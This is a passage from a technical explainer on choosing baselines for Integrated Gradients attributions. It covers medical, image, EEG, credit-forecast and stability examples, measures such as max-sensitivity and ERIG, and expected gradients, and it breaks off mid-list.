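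In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee illustrate the problem with a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Suppose a patient's blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal, and the baseline is the usual vector of zeros. Blood sugar then gets an attribution of 0, even though it is the reason the model predicts danger.

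The problem extends beyond that one patient, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the risk score is 0 when blood sugar is 70 mg/dL or higher, and rises linearly to 1 as blood sugar falls to 0. Because blood sugar is the only feature, its attribution equals the patient's risk score minus the baseline's.

| Patient's blood sugar | Risk | Attribution, baseline 0 | Attribution, baseline 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
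| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 35 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With the zero baseline, a dangerously low reading of 35 appears to reduce the risk. That is true compared with a blood sugar of 0, but no doctor would ask for that comparison. With a normal reading of 90 as the baseline, the attributions match the medical facts, though both columns satisfy completeness.

The near-zero test would catch this mistake, because the model outputs 1 when blood sugar is 0. The test is less reliable for a model with many features, where setting the other features to 0 could lower the predicted risk enough for the baseline to pass.

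Images have the same problem with colour. A black pixel matches a black baseline in all three colour channels, so it gets no credit even if it belongs to the object. In one of Sturmfels and colleagues' examples, Inception V4 correctly classifies an image of a killer whale, but the attributions leave out the black parts of the animal. If the baseline is another colour, IG ignores pixels of that colour instead.

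Sundararajan and colleagues knew about this effect, which is part of a baseline's purpose, since missing features should get no credit. It does harm only when the value that stands for "missing" can also carry information. For example, black pixels can be empty background in one photograph and part of a whale in another.

Preprocessing can also change what a zero baseline represents. Many programs subtract the mean from each input before the model receives it. After this step, a vector of zeros represents the average input, not black, so a study that reports "a zero baseline" should specify whether the zeros were set before or after preprocessing.

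### Simple replacements for black

A strip of five greyscale pixels shows which parts of a picture each common baseline hides. The pixel values run from black (0) to white (1) and are 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. The table gives the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ for each pixel. The blurred baseline replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, counting an edge pixel twice where a neighbour is missing. The random baseline is a single draw.

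| Baseline | Pixel 1 (0) | Pixel 2 (0) | Pixel 3 (0.5) | Pixel 4 (1) | Pixel 5 (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean grey, 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blurred copy | 0 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Farthest valid image | −1 | −1 | ±0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| One random image | −0.03 | −0.71 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.05 |

With a black baseline, the attributions show what the light in the picture adds to the score, and dark objects disappear.

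A mean baseline explains why a prediction differs from the prediction for an average input, so it can hide the contribution of features that are near their average values. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations from the study of convection whose solutions trace a shape like a butterfly's wings. Near the centre, between the wings, a slight change in the variables x or y can decide which wing the forecast ends up on, and the plain gradient is largest there. IG with the mean state as its baseline gives all three variables little credit there, probably because the two wings mirror each other, so x and y both average about zero, which is also their value at the centre.

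Higgs and colleagues regard small attributions near the mean as correct for this kind of question. They are more concerned that the mean may be a state that never occurs, which is common when there are many variables. A model trained on real weather has no examples of such a state in its training data. They suggest that forecasters could instead use the average for the time of year, a reference forecast or another member of the same ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points). Choosing a baseline explicitly makes it clear which question the user is asking.

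**A blurred copy** of the image loses detail but keeps the broad layout, which fits most people's idea of missing visual information. The attributions then reflect what the detail adds. In the strip, only the two pixels beside the grey one have a nonzero factor, because the blurred value equals the original everywhere else. Sturmfels and colleagues describe this as a bias towards high-frequency information, meaning places where a pixel differs from its neighbours. A large, evenly coloured object gets credit mostly along its outline. The user must also choose the width of the blur. If the blur is too weak, the network may still recognise the object, leaving little difference in output to divide among the pixels.

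The **farthest valid image** baseline sets each pixel to whichever end of the allowed range is farther from its actual value. The difference is always at least half the range, so no colour is hidden by matching the baseline. But the result is a harsh negative of the photograph, with dark pixels turned white, light ones turned black, and the outlines still visible. Sturmfels and colleagues object that such a baseline holds a lot of information about the input when it is supposed to hold none.

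Using **one random image** as the baseline doesn't favour any colour, and it compares a structured picture with an unstructured one. But any single draw will match the input at some pixels by chance. If the baseline's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 1,000 of them will fall within 0.01 of a mid-grey input of 224 by 224 pixels. Those pixels get almost no credit, and a new draw would affect a different thousand. Averaging over many draws, as expected gradients does, removes these chance gaps in the attribution.

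A noise baseline can also be designed to preserve some properties of the data. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) applies IG to models that detect depression from recordings of brain activity, using two baselines. One is zero, which represents no signal. The other is Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data, which keeps a recording's general statistics but breaks up its patterns over time. Attributions from the zero baseline show what the presence of a signal contributes, while those from the noise baseline show what its timing contributes, and a clinician would use the two results differently.

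### How much the choice changes a score

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the baseline using the image network ResNet18 and 500 ImageNet photographs. Their score, DiffID, tests how well the attributions rank the pixels. The test tracks the network's confidence while adding pixels back to an emptied picture, and again while deleting them from the full picture, starting with the highest attributions each time. If the ranking is good, confidence rises early in the first part and falls early in the second. DiffID is the difference between the areas under the two confidence curves.

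The table includes two other path methods. At each step, Guided IG changes the features with the smallest gradients first. Spectral IG, which Kim and colleagues propose, adds the coarse structure of the image before the fine detail.

| Method | Black baseline | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

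For plain IG, replacing the black image with a blurred copy nearly doubles the score. Kim and colleagues read the table as evidence that Spectral IG is robust to the choice of baseline, since its scores vary by only 0.03, compared with 0.15 for IG. That is a fair reading, but the baseline also affects how the methods compare. Spectral IG leads IG by 0.189 with a black baseline but by only 0.010 with a blurred one, and with the mean colour, Guided IG overtakes Spectral IG. Much of the apparent advantage of a better path therefore comes from comparing it with IG on a poor baseline.

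These scores show that black, the usual default baseline for images, deserves no special trust, but they do not prove that blurring is the best choice. DiffID also has to replace deleted pixels with some value, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this value can determine which attribution method scores best, even for a linear model.

### A healthy version of the same patient

Medical images make the missing-value problem worse because disease can appear as the absence of a signal. In manometry, which records pressure along the oesophagus, a disorder may show up as missing pressure waves, where the recorded values are low. A zero baseline is close to those values, so the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ is close to zero in the region that shows the disorder.

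Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, call the original near-zero requirement basic missingness. They propose a stricter one, semantic missingness, which requires the baseline to have a neutral score for the disease, look like a realistic medical image and stay close to the input. An image that meets all three conditions is a counterfactual, the same scan as it might look if the patient were healthy. The attribution is then meant to identify which parts of the scan make the model score it as diseased.

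This approach makes IG's main fault useful. If the counterfactual differs from the scan only in the diseased pixels, all other pixels have a factor of zero and get no credit, so the diseased pixels share the whole of f(x) − f(x'). No real counterfactual is that exact, but Geiger and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently smooth model, the error relative to this ideal is at most a constant times the distance between the baseline used and the perfect one. This limits only the worst case, so a closer baseline can still produce a larger error on a particular scan.

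They generated counterfactuals in two ways. The first used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. They adjusted the code until the classifier classified the reconstruction as healthy. The second used a diffusion model, which added noise to the image and then removed it while guiding the result towards a healthy image, without using the classifier. They compared the attributions with regions marked as diseased in manometry recordings, chest X-rays and brain scans. The table gives the share of the total attribution that fell outside the marked region, so lower is better.

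| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Ones | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred copy | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| One uniform noise image | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| One random healthy scan | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Counterfactual (autoencoder) | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Counterfactual (diffusion) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The counterfactual baselines do best overall, but their advantage varies. It is clear for manometry, where a baseline of zeros hides the disease. For chest X-rays, a simple blur beats one of the two counterfactuals and comes close to the other. For brain scans, zeros do far better than the other standard baselines and only a little worse than the counterfactuals. A healthy scan from another patient does not reliably help, which suggests that the baseline has to match the individual.

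Even the best result for chest X-rays leaves 85% of the attribution outside the marked region. Some of that may be correct, because the classifier may use information from elsewhere in the image. Agreement with a marked region shows that an explanation is medically plausible, but it doesn't show what the model did.

Counterfactual baselines could also hide a model's shortcuts. Suppose a classifier relies partly on a text label that one hospital prints on its X-rays. If the generator changes the lungs but not the label, the label has the same value in both images and gets zero credit. Checking f(x') helps because the classifier is probably responding to something the generator did not remove if the score stays high on the supposedly healthy image.

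That check is weaker for the autoencoder, because its search continues until the classifier's score falls. Such a search could also produce the adversarial baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues warned about. Geiger and colleagues tested for this and found that their counterfactuals moved towards real healthy images, with the changes concentrated in clinically relevant areas. The main practical drawback is that someone has to train a generative model and run it for every scan.

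### A baseline defined by the model's output

Another approach chooses the baseline by the model's output instead of the image's appearance. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, argues that an uninformative baseline is one that makes the classifier as uncertain as possible, as measured by entropy. Entropy is highest when every class has the same probability, which is 0.001 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The attributions then explain the change from these equal probabilities to the model's prediction.

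Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, build both the baseline and the path from this idea. Their method works backwards from the input:

1. Compute the model's probabilities for the input.
2. Plot a route from these probabilities to equal ones. The route is the shortest path under the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
3. Change the picture in small steps so that the model's probabilities follow the route. Limits on the step size and a penalty on rough, speckled changes keep the picture from turning into an adversarial example.
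4. Add up the gradients of the class score along the pictures actually visited, and reverse the sign so that the attributions run from the end of the route to the input.

The small steps may not bring the model to equal probabilities. Apart from numerical error, the attributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the score of the last picture reached, whether or not the model is undecided there. A small completeness gap therefore doesn't show whether the method reached its intended baseline. Martino and Tschiatschek report the two errors separately and find that a tighter limit on changes to the picture usually reduced the completeness gap but left the final probabilities further from equal.

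Equal class probabilities at the baseline also don't determine the total that the attributions must sum to. Softmax returns equal probabilities whenever all the raw class scores are equal, whether they are all 0 or all 7. If f is the raw score, as it is in FRInGe, its value at such a baseline can be any number. The totals for two photographs may therefore be measured from different starting points, and the near-zero condition must be checked separately.

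Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six ImageNet networks. On five of the six, FRInGe had the highest average score on a test of whether the size of the attributions tracks the model's confidence as pixels are restored to the image. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, against 0.443 for IG with a fixed baseline. Blur IG, which integrates along a path of decreasing blur, came close with 0.577 and did better than FRInGe on tests that depend mainly on the ranking of the pixels. Those tests removed pixels by blurring, which may have favoured Blur IG.

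When the input changed slightly, FRInGe's attributions were typically more stable than IG's on two of the networks and less stable on the other four. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the baseline, because FRInGe also changes the path and adds smoothing. The method hides the reference itself, because the final picture differs for each photograph and each network, and a user has to look at it to know what the photograph was compared with.

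### When the comparison point is real

All of these baselines represent hypothetical inputs. Sometimes the comparison is with an input that actually occurred, and that input can be used as the baseline.

*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes such a case from banking. American banks forecast their credit losses repeatedly, for the Federal Reserve's reviews of bank capital and for their own accounts. Between two runs, the loans, the economic scenario and the models may all change, and risk managers have to explain why the forecast changed. The first run is the natural baseline and the second is the input. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the two forecasts.

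A simplified forecast has the same form as the product x₁x₂. Suppose that the loss is the default rate times the amount lent. In the first run, 2% of $100 million gives a loss of $2 million. In the second, 3% of $120 million gives $3.6 million. The gap is $1.6 million, and IG divides it as follows:

- The default rate rose by 0.01, and the amount lent averaged $110 million along the line, so the rate gets $1.1 million.
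- The amount lent rose by $20 million, and the rate averaged 2.5%, so the amount gets $0.5 million.

Banks often replace one input at a time instead and record each change in the forecast. The changes also add up to $1.6 million, but the split depends on the order. The rate is credited with $1 million if it changes first and $1.2 million if it changes second. IG doesn't require an arbitrary choice of order.

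With a zero baseline, the whole $3.6 million would be divided equally between the two inputs, and the manager would not learn why the forecast had moved. Averaging over several plausible first runs would not explain the move either. Mei and Lin point out that the attributions would then add up to the gap from an average forecast instead of the change that the bank has to account for.

An input that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution, which is also harmless here. The input had the same value in both runs, so it did not contribute to the change in the forecast, and zero is correct however much the forecast depends on it.

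The method still needs inputs that can change gradually. A bank cannot move 40% of the way from one version of its software to the next, and two runs may contain different loans. Many risk models also sort continuous quantities into bands, so the forecast jumps at the edge of each band and is flat in between, and the gradient misses the change. Mei and Lin recommend Shapley values for such inputs, possibly alongside IG for the continuous ones. They work out the methods but don't test them on actual forecasts, so the argument for a fixed baseline here rests on the question being asked rather than on measured performance.

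## Measuring how noise in the input or the baseline changes the attributions

A bank that compares two of its own forecast runs has both the input and the baseline on file, but most people who compute attributions know them less precisely. Input noise is measurement error in the input, such as when a blood-sugar meter reads a few units too high. Baseline noise is uncertainty about the reference. For example, the mean of a training set changes when someone collects a new sample, and a normal blood sugar might be 85 or 95 instead of 90.

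Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, object that completeness is usually stated for one fixed baseline vector, which doesn't account for noise in the input or the baseline. They instead add Gaussian noise to a clean baseline. How much the objection matters for a given model depends on how much its attributions change under such noise, which anyone who can run the model can measure.

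In a linear model, the attribution of feature i is its weight times xᵢ − x'ᵢ, so an input one unit too high has the same effect as a baseline one unit too low. In other models, input noise and baseline noise can have very different effects. The earlier risk score, for example, is zero above a blood sugar of 70 and rises to 1 as blood sugar falls to 0. For a patient at 35, baselines of 85, 90 and 95 all give the same attribution, but an error of 7 in the patient's own reading changes it by 0.1.

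### The product x₁x₂ with a slightly wrong baseline

For the product x₁x₂ with input (1, 1), suppose the baseline is (a, b) instead of (0, 0). Along the line, x₂ averages (1 + b)/2, and this is the average slope for feature 1, which changes by 1 − a. The same reasoning applies to feature 2, so

IG₁ = (1 − a)(1 + b)/2 and IG₂ = (1 − b)(1 + a)/2,

and the two add up to 1 − ab. The table compares an error of 0.2 in each baseline value with an error of the same size in each input value.

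| Input | Baseline | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (1, 1) | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.32 | 0.72 | 1.04 |
| (1.2, 0.8) | (0, 0) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

With the noisy baseline, feature 2's attribution is more than twice feature 1's, while the total rises by only 4%. The total changes by the product of the two errors, which is tiny when both are small, but the difference between the attributions is b − a. If only one baseline value is wrong, the total doesn't change. This is why the baseline (0, 5) in the previous section gave attributions of 3 and −2 but still a total of 1.

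The completeness gap is zero in every row, so neither passing the sum check nor having a total that hardly changes across baselines is evidence that the shares are stable.

The equal split in the last row is specific to this model, where IG with a zero baseline gives each feature half of x₁x₂ for any input. For min(x₁, x₂), as in the earlier comparison with the Shapley value, a tiny change in the input can move all the credit from one feature to the other, so input noise can change the shares as much as baseline noise can.

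### Max-sensitivity, and a test for both kinds of noise

Yeh and colleagues measure the effect of input noise by max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution vector when the input moves by at most a radius r:

max-sensitivity = max ‖A(y) − A(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

Here A(x) is the vector of attributions for the input x, and ‖·‖ is a measure of length, usually Euclidean. In the running example, if each input value can move by up to 0.2, the worst case is (1.2, 1.2). Both shares then rise from 0.50 to 0.72, which gives a max-sensitivity of 0.31.

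An older measure, the local Lipschitz constant, divides the change in the attributions by the distance the input moved. It can become extremely large in ReLU networks. In the one-variable ReLU example, the slope drops from 1 to 0 at x = 1, so the constant for the plain gradient is about 1,000 at x = 0.999 and grows without limit as x approaches 1. The max-sensitivity at x = 0.999 is only 1. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity for this reason, and because random sampling is enough to estimate it.

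The definition moves only the input, so a low max-sensitivity is no reassurance about the baseline. It also reduces everything to one number. A fuller test keeps the two kinds of noise apart:

1. Choose a realistic noise size for each kind. For the input, this might be the instrument's stated error. For a mean baseline, it might be how much the mean varies between random subsets of the training data.
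2. Hold the baseline fixed, draw about 50 noisy inputs and compute the attributions for each.
3. Hold the input fixed, draw about 50 noisy baselines and compute the attributions again, running the model on each new baseline to get f(x').
4. Check the completeness gap of every draw. If some gaps are large, use more integration steps before going on, because numerical error would otherwise count as instability.
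5. For each kind of noise, record the spread of every share and, separately, the spread of the total.

For the product x₁x₂, these spreads have exact values. Independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2 in each number gives the following standard deviations.

| Source of noise | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Input | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.286 |

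Each share is equally uncertain in both rows, but the total is about seven times as uncertain under input noise as under baseline noise. Input noise moves the two shares in the same direction, while baseline noise usually moves them in opposite directions, so the errors nearly cancel in the sum. In this example, the total alone would therefore make baseline noise appear to have little effect.

*Show or Suppress?* (2021) uses the same kind of sampling for input error. It draws hypothetical inputs from the error distribution, computes the attributions for each, and plots the distribution of attributions for every uncertain feature instead of a single bar. This suits a reader who needs to know whether one feature really outranks another.

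Multiplying the rate at which each attribution changes with each noisy number by the size of the noise takes less computation than sampling. In the running example with baseline noise, this method gives 0.141 for the shares, close to the exact figure of 0.143. It gives 0 for the total because the total's slope at (0, 0) is zero, though its curvature is not. *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (2025) compares sampled and analytical estimates for neural networks and finds that attribution methods often fail to propagate uncertainty reliably.

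### Imperceptible changes to photographs

Concern about unstable attributions goes back at least to Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They took 512 photographs that the image network SqueezeNet classified correctly and searched for imperceptible changes that altered the attribution map but not the predicted class. They tested the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and IG.

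Random noise alone changed the attributions substantially. When each pixel value was moved up or down by 8 at random, the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average, for all three methods. A search for more damaging changes then repeatedly adjusted the picture in whatever direction most increased the difference between the maps. In one case, the credit for recognising a trailer truck moved to a cloud above it. IG was the hardest of the three methods to disturb, but it was still clearly vulnerable.

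Ghorbani and colleagues trace the effect partly to the number of inputs. Consider a model that applies a curved function to a weighted sum of n features, with weights of equal size whose squares add up to 1. Random changes of size ε in every feature mostly cancel and shift the weighted sum by about ε. Changes whose signs match the weights shift it by ε√n, which is almost 390 times as much for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. This is why 50 random draws can miss the worst case, and why a sampled max-sensitivity is a lower bound. This simple model doesn't explain the altered rankings, because all of its slopes grow or shrink by the same factor.

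### Entropy-Regularized IG

A newer method tries to make the shares themselves more stable. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, start from the small change in output over each step of the line and divide it among the features by a set of weights. If gᵢ is the slope for feature i at that step, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / (exp(g₁²/τ) + … + exp(gₙ²/τ)).

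This is the softmax function applied to the squared slopes. The temperature τ controls how evenly the weights are spread, from nearly all on the steepest feature when τ is small to almost equal when τ is large. Among all weights that keep the weighted average of the squared slopes at a chosen level, these have the highest entropy, meaning they are as close to equal as that condition allows.

A feature's attribution is its weight times the change in output, summed over all steps. The weights add up to 1 at every step, so the features together receive exactly the change in output at that step, and f(x) − f(x') over the whole line. This works with any number of steps and any weights that add up to 1. The completeness gap is therefore always zero, as with IG-Lens, and can't help judge the result.

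In the running example with τ = 3, the method (ERIG) gives attributions of 0.50 and 0.50 for the clean baseline. For the noisy baseline (0.2, −0.2), it gives 0.51 and 0.53, whereas IG gives 0.32 and 0.72.

ERIG gives up the dummy property to gain this stability. A feature that the model does not use has a slope of 0, but exp(0) is 1, so its weight is never zero. For the model f = x₁ with input (1, 1) and a zero baseline, ERIG at τ = 3 gives 0.58 to feature 1 and 0.42 to feature 2, which has no effect on the output. A smaller τ would reduce that error but make the weights more sensitive to changes in the slopes.

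Myana and colleagues divide the effect of a small input change into two parts. Let v be the rate at which the output changes along the line, and let Δ mark a change caused by the noise. Then

change in attribution i ≈ ∫₀¹ (wᵢ × Δv + v × Δwᵢ) dt.

The model-response term, wᵢ × Δv, divides the change in the model's output among the features according to the old weights. The weight-variation term, v × Δwᵢ, redistributes the old output among the features. Because the weights add up to 1 before and after the change, the weight-variation terms sum to zero across the features, and the total reflects only the model's response.

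The same split applies to IG in the running example, where the noisy baseline changed the shares by −0.18 and +0.22. The model response contributes +0.02 to each share, which accounts for the rise of 0.04 in the total. Weight variation contributes −0.20 and +0.20, which cancel in the total, so the sum check can't detect them.

For ERIG, Myana and colleagues prove that the upper bound on weight variation halves when τ doubles, while the bound on the model response doesn't depend on τ. The proof assumes that the gradient never jumps, which is false for ReLU networks. They apply the proof to a slightly blurred version of such a network, but their bound on how fast the gradient can change grows indefinitely as the blur shrinks, so the guarantee for the original network is weak. The theorem also doesn't determine a good τ, because nobody can compute its constants for a large network. They chose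 τ = 3 by trying values from 0.001 to 1,000.

### How much of the stability is a matter of scale

Myana and colleagues tested six methods on six image networks, using 100 ImageNet photographs and 50 random changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value. They measured max-sensitivity and relative input stability, which comes from *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022). Relative input stability is the largest ratio of the percentage change in the attributions to the percentage change in the input, so it can compare methods whose attributions differ in scale. The table shows the results for ResNet101, and lower is better in both columns. IDGI weights features in proportion to their squared slopes, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

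| Method | Max-sensitivity | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.687 | 30.3 |
| Guided IG | 0.372 | 88.4 |
| Blur IG | 0.175 | 12.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 102.3 |
| IDGI | 0.010 | 18.7 |
| ERIG | 0.000086 | 1.1 |

By max-sensitivity, ERIG is about 8,000 times as stable as IG. By the relative measure it is 28 times as stable, which is still a large improvement. The rest of the difference comes from the size of the attributions. If a method divided the output equally among ResNet101's 150,528 input values, its attribution vector would be tiny, and a change of 0.1 in the output would move it by only 0.00026. We would therefore expect almost equal shares to give a max-sensitivity near 0.0001, whether or not they are meaningful.

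There is separate evidence that ERIG's shares carry some information. When Myana and colleagues restored pixels in order of attribution and tracked ResNet101's confidence, ERIG scored 0.489, against 0.395 for IG and 0.492 for IDGI. But this test uses only the ranking of the pixels, which can be good even if their shares differ by minute amounts, so someone who needs the shares as amounts can't rely on the test.

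ERIG also has the best relative stability on the other five ImageNet networks, beating the runner-up by a factor of 1.4 to 13. For a vision transformer on pet photographs, however, it had the worst relative stability of all six methods (26.0, against 10.2 for IG), even though its max-sensitivity was still the lowest. Comparisons of methods should include a relative measure, because max-sensitivity improves automatically when a method's attributions shrink.

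Perturbations found by searching for harmful directions, as Ghorbani and colleagues did, changed IG's attributions roughly two to four times as much as randomly sampled ones had. ERIG still did better on every network than IG and IDGI, the only other methods in that test.

Stability tests also take a lot of compute. At 200 integration steps per map, testing 100 pictures with 50 changes each requires a million model evaluations. Myana and colleagues propose estimating the noise in a single attribution map instead, which takes much less compute. Across networks and methods other than ERIG, this estimate ranks results much as max-sensitivity does (a correlation of at least 0.84), but its correlation with the relative measure is only 0.17 to 0.23. The estimate probably has the same dependence on scale.

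### Twelve baselines

Myana and colleagues also ran ERIG with twelve baselines on two of the networks, ResNet101 and the vision transformer EVA-02. The table shows seven of these baselines. Overlap measures how well the attribution map agrees with the outline of the object, and higher is better. Relative input stability is defined as before.

| Baseline | Overlap, EVA-02 | Overlap, ResNet101 | Relative stability, EVA-02 | Relative stability, ResNet101 |
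|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.132 | 0.162 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Mean colour | 0.123 | 0.156 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| One random colour | 0.125 | 0.156 | 1.5 | 89.6 |
| Blurred copy | 0.097 | 0.154 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Uniform noise | 0.091 | 0.166 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.032 | 0.158 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Shuffled blocks | 0.027 | 0.137 | 47.5 | 49.9 |

Baselines of a single colour give much the same overlap as black. The effects of the others vary between networks, so they can't be predicted from the baseline alone. Replacing black with Gaussian noise reduces the overlap for EVA-02 by three quarters but leaves ResNet101 almost unaffected. A random colour is harmless for EVA-02 but makes the attributions for ResNet101 about 80 times less stable. A baseline tested on one network therefore needs to be tested again on another.

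Using the same black baseline for all the methods doesn't show that Myana and colleagues' comparison with other methods still holds, although they argue that it does, because they varied the baseline only for ERIG. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, changing the baseline from black to the mean colour put a different method in the lead.

The table doesn't measure baseline noise either. For the stability columns, the input changes while each baseline stays fixed, and the overlap columns score each baseline's maps separately. Two baselines can have equal scores but give the same pixel quite different shares. Detecting this requires subtracting one map from the other for the same photograph, which step 3 of the test makes possible.

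### When an attribution ought to move

Yeh and colleagues point out that their measure, max-sensitivity, is zero for an attribution that ignores both the model and the input and always returns the same numbers, so low sensitivity can't be the only goal. They add that some models respond sharply to small changes, in which case a faithful attribution has to change too. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly argue that their altered maps reflect fragility in the network, because the gradient correctly describes the network at both the original and the altered picture.

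*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) proves a limit on how fast attributions can change for methods such as SHAP, which compare the model's outputs with and without certain features. The limit depends on how fast the model's output can change and on how the method removes features. A slowly changing output does not guarantee slowly changing IG attributions, because IG depends on the model's gradients. For example, the output of min(x₁, x₂) never changes faster than its inputs, but with a baseline of zero, IG attributes all of it to the smaller input, so the attribution jumps from one input to the other when they cross.

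Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that most stability tests count faults in the model as faults in the attribution method. For one test picture, adding random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel value made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. The copies look alike to a person, but the network assigns them to different classes. Kiourti and colleagues instead compare attributions only between inputs that are close to each other and have similar raw scores for the predicted class. They train a small generative network for each picture to produce such inputs.

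This measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for well-trained and badly trained networks. The order changed under a conventional sensitivity score, which placed IG last on the well-trained network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and fourth on the badly trained one. Kiourti and colleagues take the consistent order as a sign that they are measuring the method and not the model. This is only weak evidence, since a measure that didn't depend on the model at all would be just as consistent. They also set a generous tolerance, allowing the raw score to differ by up to 5. If the scores of the other classes stay the same, a drop of 5 divides the odds of the predicted class by about 150.

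Matching the outputs also has a flaw in principle. For the model x₁ + x₂ with a zero baseline, the inputs (1, 1) and (1.2, 0.8) both give an output of 2. Their correct attributions are (1, 1) and (1.2, 0.8), but a test that expects equal outputs to have equal attributions would count this difference as instability. It is better to record the changes in the input, the output and each share side by side. A 20% change in a share is reasonable when its feature also changes by 20%, but for min(x₁, x₂) a share can go from 1 to 0 when one feature changes by 2% and the output by 1%.

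The objection applies only to input noise. When only the baseline changes, the input and the model's output for it stay the same, so the change in attributions doesn't reflect a change in the model's response at the input. In the running example, f(1, 1) is still 1 when feature 1's share drops from 0.50 to 0.32. If someone chose the baseline (0.2, −0.2) on purpose, the new shares are correct for that baseline. If the intended baseline was (0, 0) and the difference is estimation error, feature 1's share is wrong by 0.18, but the completeness gap is still zero and so doesn't reveal the error.

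## Averaging over a distribution of baselines

A baseline of (0.2, −0.2) instead of (0, 0) lowers feature 1's share from 0.50 to 0.32, and the opposite error, (−0.2, 0.2), raises it to 0.72. The average of the two results is 0.52, much closer to the clean value, and averaging over many noisy baselines should come closer still. Expected gradients averages attributions over baselines in this way. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek et al., 2019) introduced the method mainly to avoid choosing one arbitrary reference.

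### A double average

Let D be a distribution of baselines, such as Gaussian noise or the training data. Expected gradients is the average of the IG attributions over D:

EGᵢ(x) = E[IGᵢ(x, x')], with x' drawn from D.

IG already contains an average, over positions α on the line from x' to x. Erion and colleagues merge the two averages into one:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x' + α(x − x'))], where x' is drawn from D and α is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

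For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), a baseline (a, b) gives feature 1 a share of (1 − a)(1 + b)/2. If a and b are independent Gaussian errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, then 1 − a and 1 + b each average 1, so feature 1's share averages exactly 1/2, as does feature 2's.

### The attributions now explain a different quantity

For any single baseline, the IG attributions add up to f(x) − f(x'). Averaging both sides over D leaves f(x) unchanged, because x is fixed, and turns f(x') into its mean:

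EG₁ + … + EGₙ = f(x) − E[f(x')].

This is completeness in expectation. When D is the training data, the reference is the model's average prediction, which is also the usual choice for the constant φ₀ in SHAP.

A model's mean output generally differs from its output at the mean input. The earlier risk score is 0 for blood sugar readings of 70 and above, and rises to 1 as blood sugar falls to 0. If half of all patients have a reading of 35 and half have 105, the mean reading is 70, where the risk is 0, but the mean risk is 0.25. A patient at 35 therefore gets an attribution of 0.5 with the mean input as the baseline and 0.25 with expected gradients. For a patient at 105, the attributions are 0 and −0.25 respectively.

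Both attributions are complete, but the first compares the patient's risk with that of a person whose reading is 70, and the second compares it with the average risk in the population. If only one patient in ten has the low reading, the mean risk drops to 0.05 and the first patient's attribution rises to 0.45, although neither the patient nor the model has changed. For this reason, Mei and Lin want banks that use the method to give the baseline population a clear economic meaning and keep a record of it.

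The dummy property and linearity still hold after averaging because they hold for each baseline separately. Symmetry, under which interchangeable features with equal values get equal attributions, also requires D to treat the two features alike. Erion and colleagues state it without this condition. For the model x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), a distribution with means 0 and 0.5 gives attributions of 1 and 0.5.

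### Computing it by sampling

Nobody can average over every possible baseline, so programs draw a sample:

1. Choose the output f, the input x, the distribution D and a number of draws k. Fix the random seed so that someone else can repeat the calculation.
2. For each draw, pick a baseline x' from D and a position α between 0 and 1.
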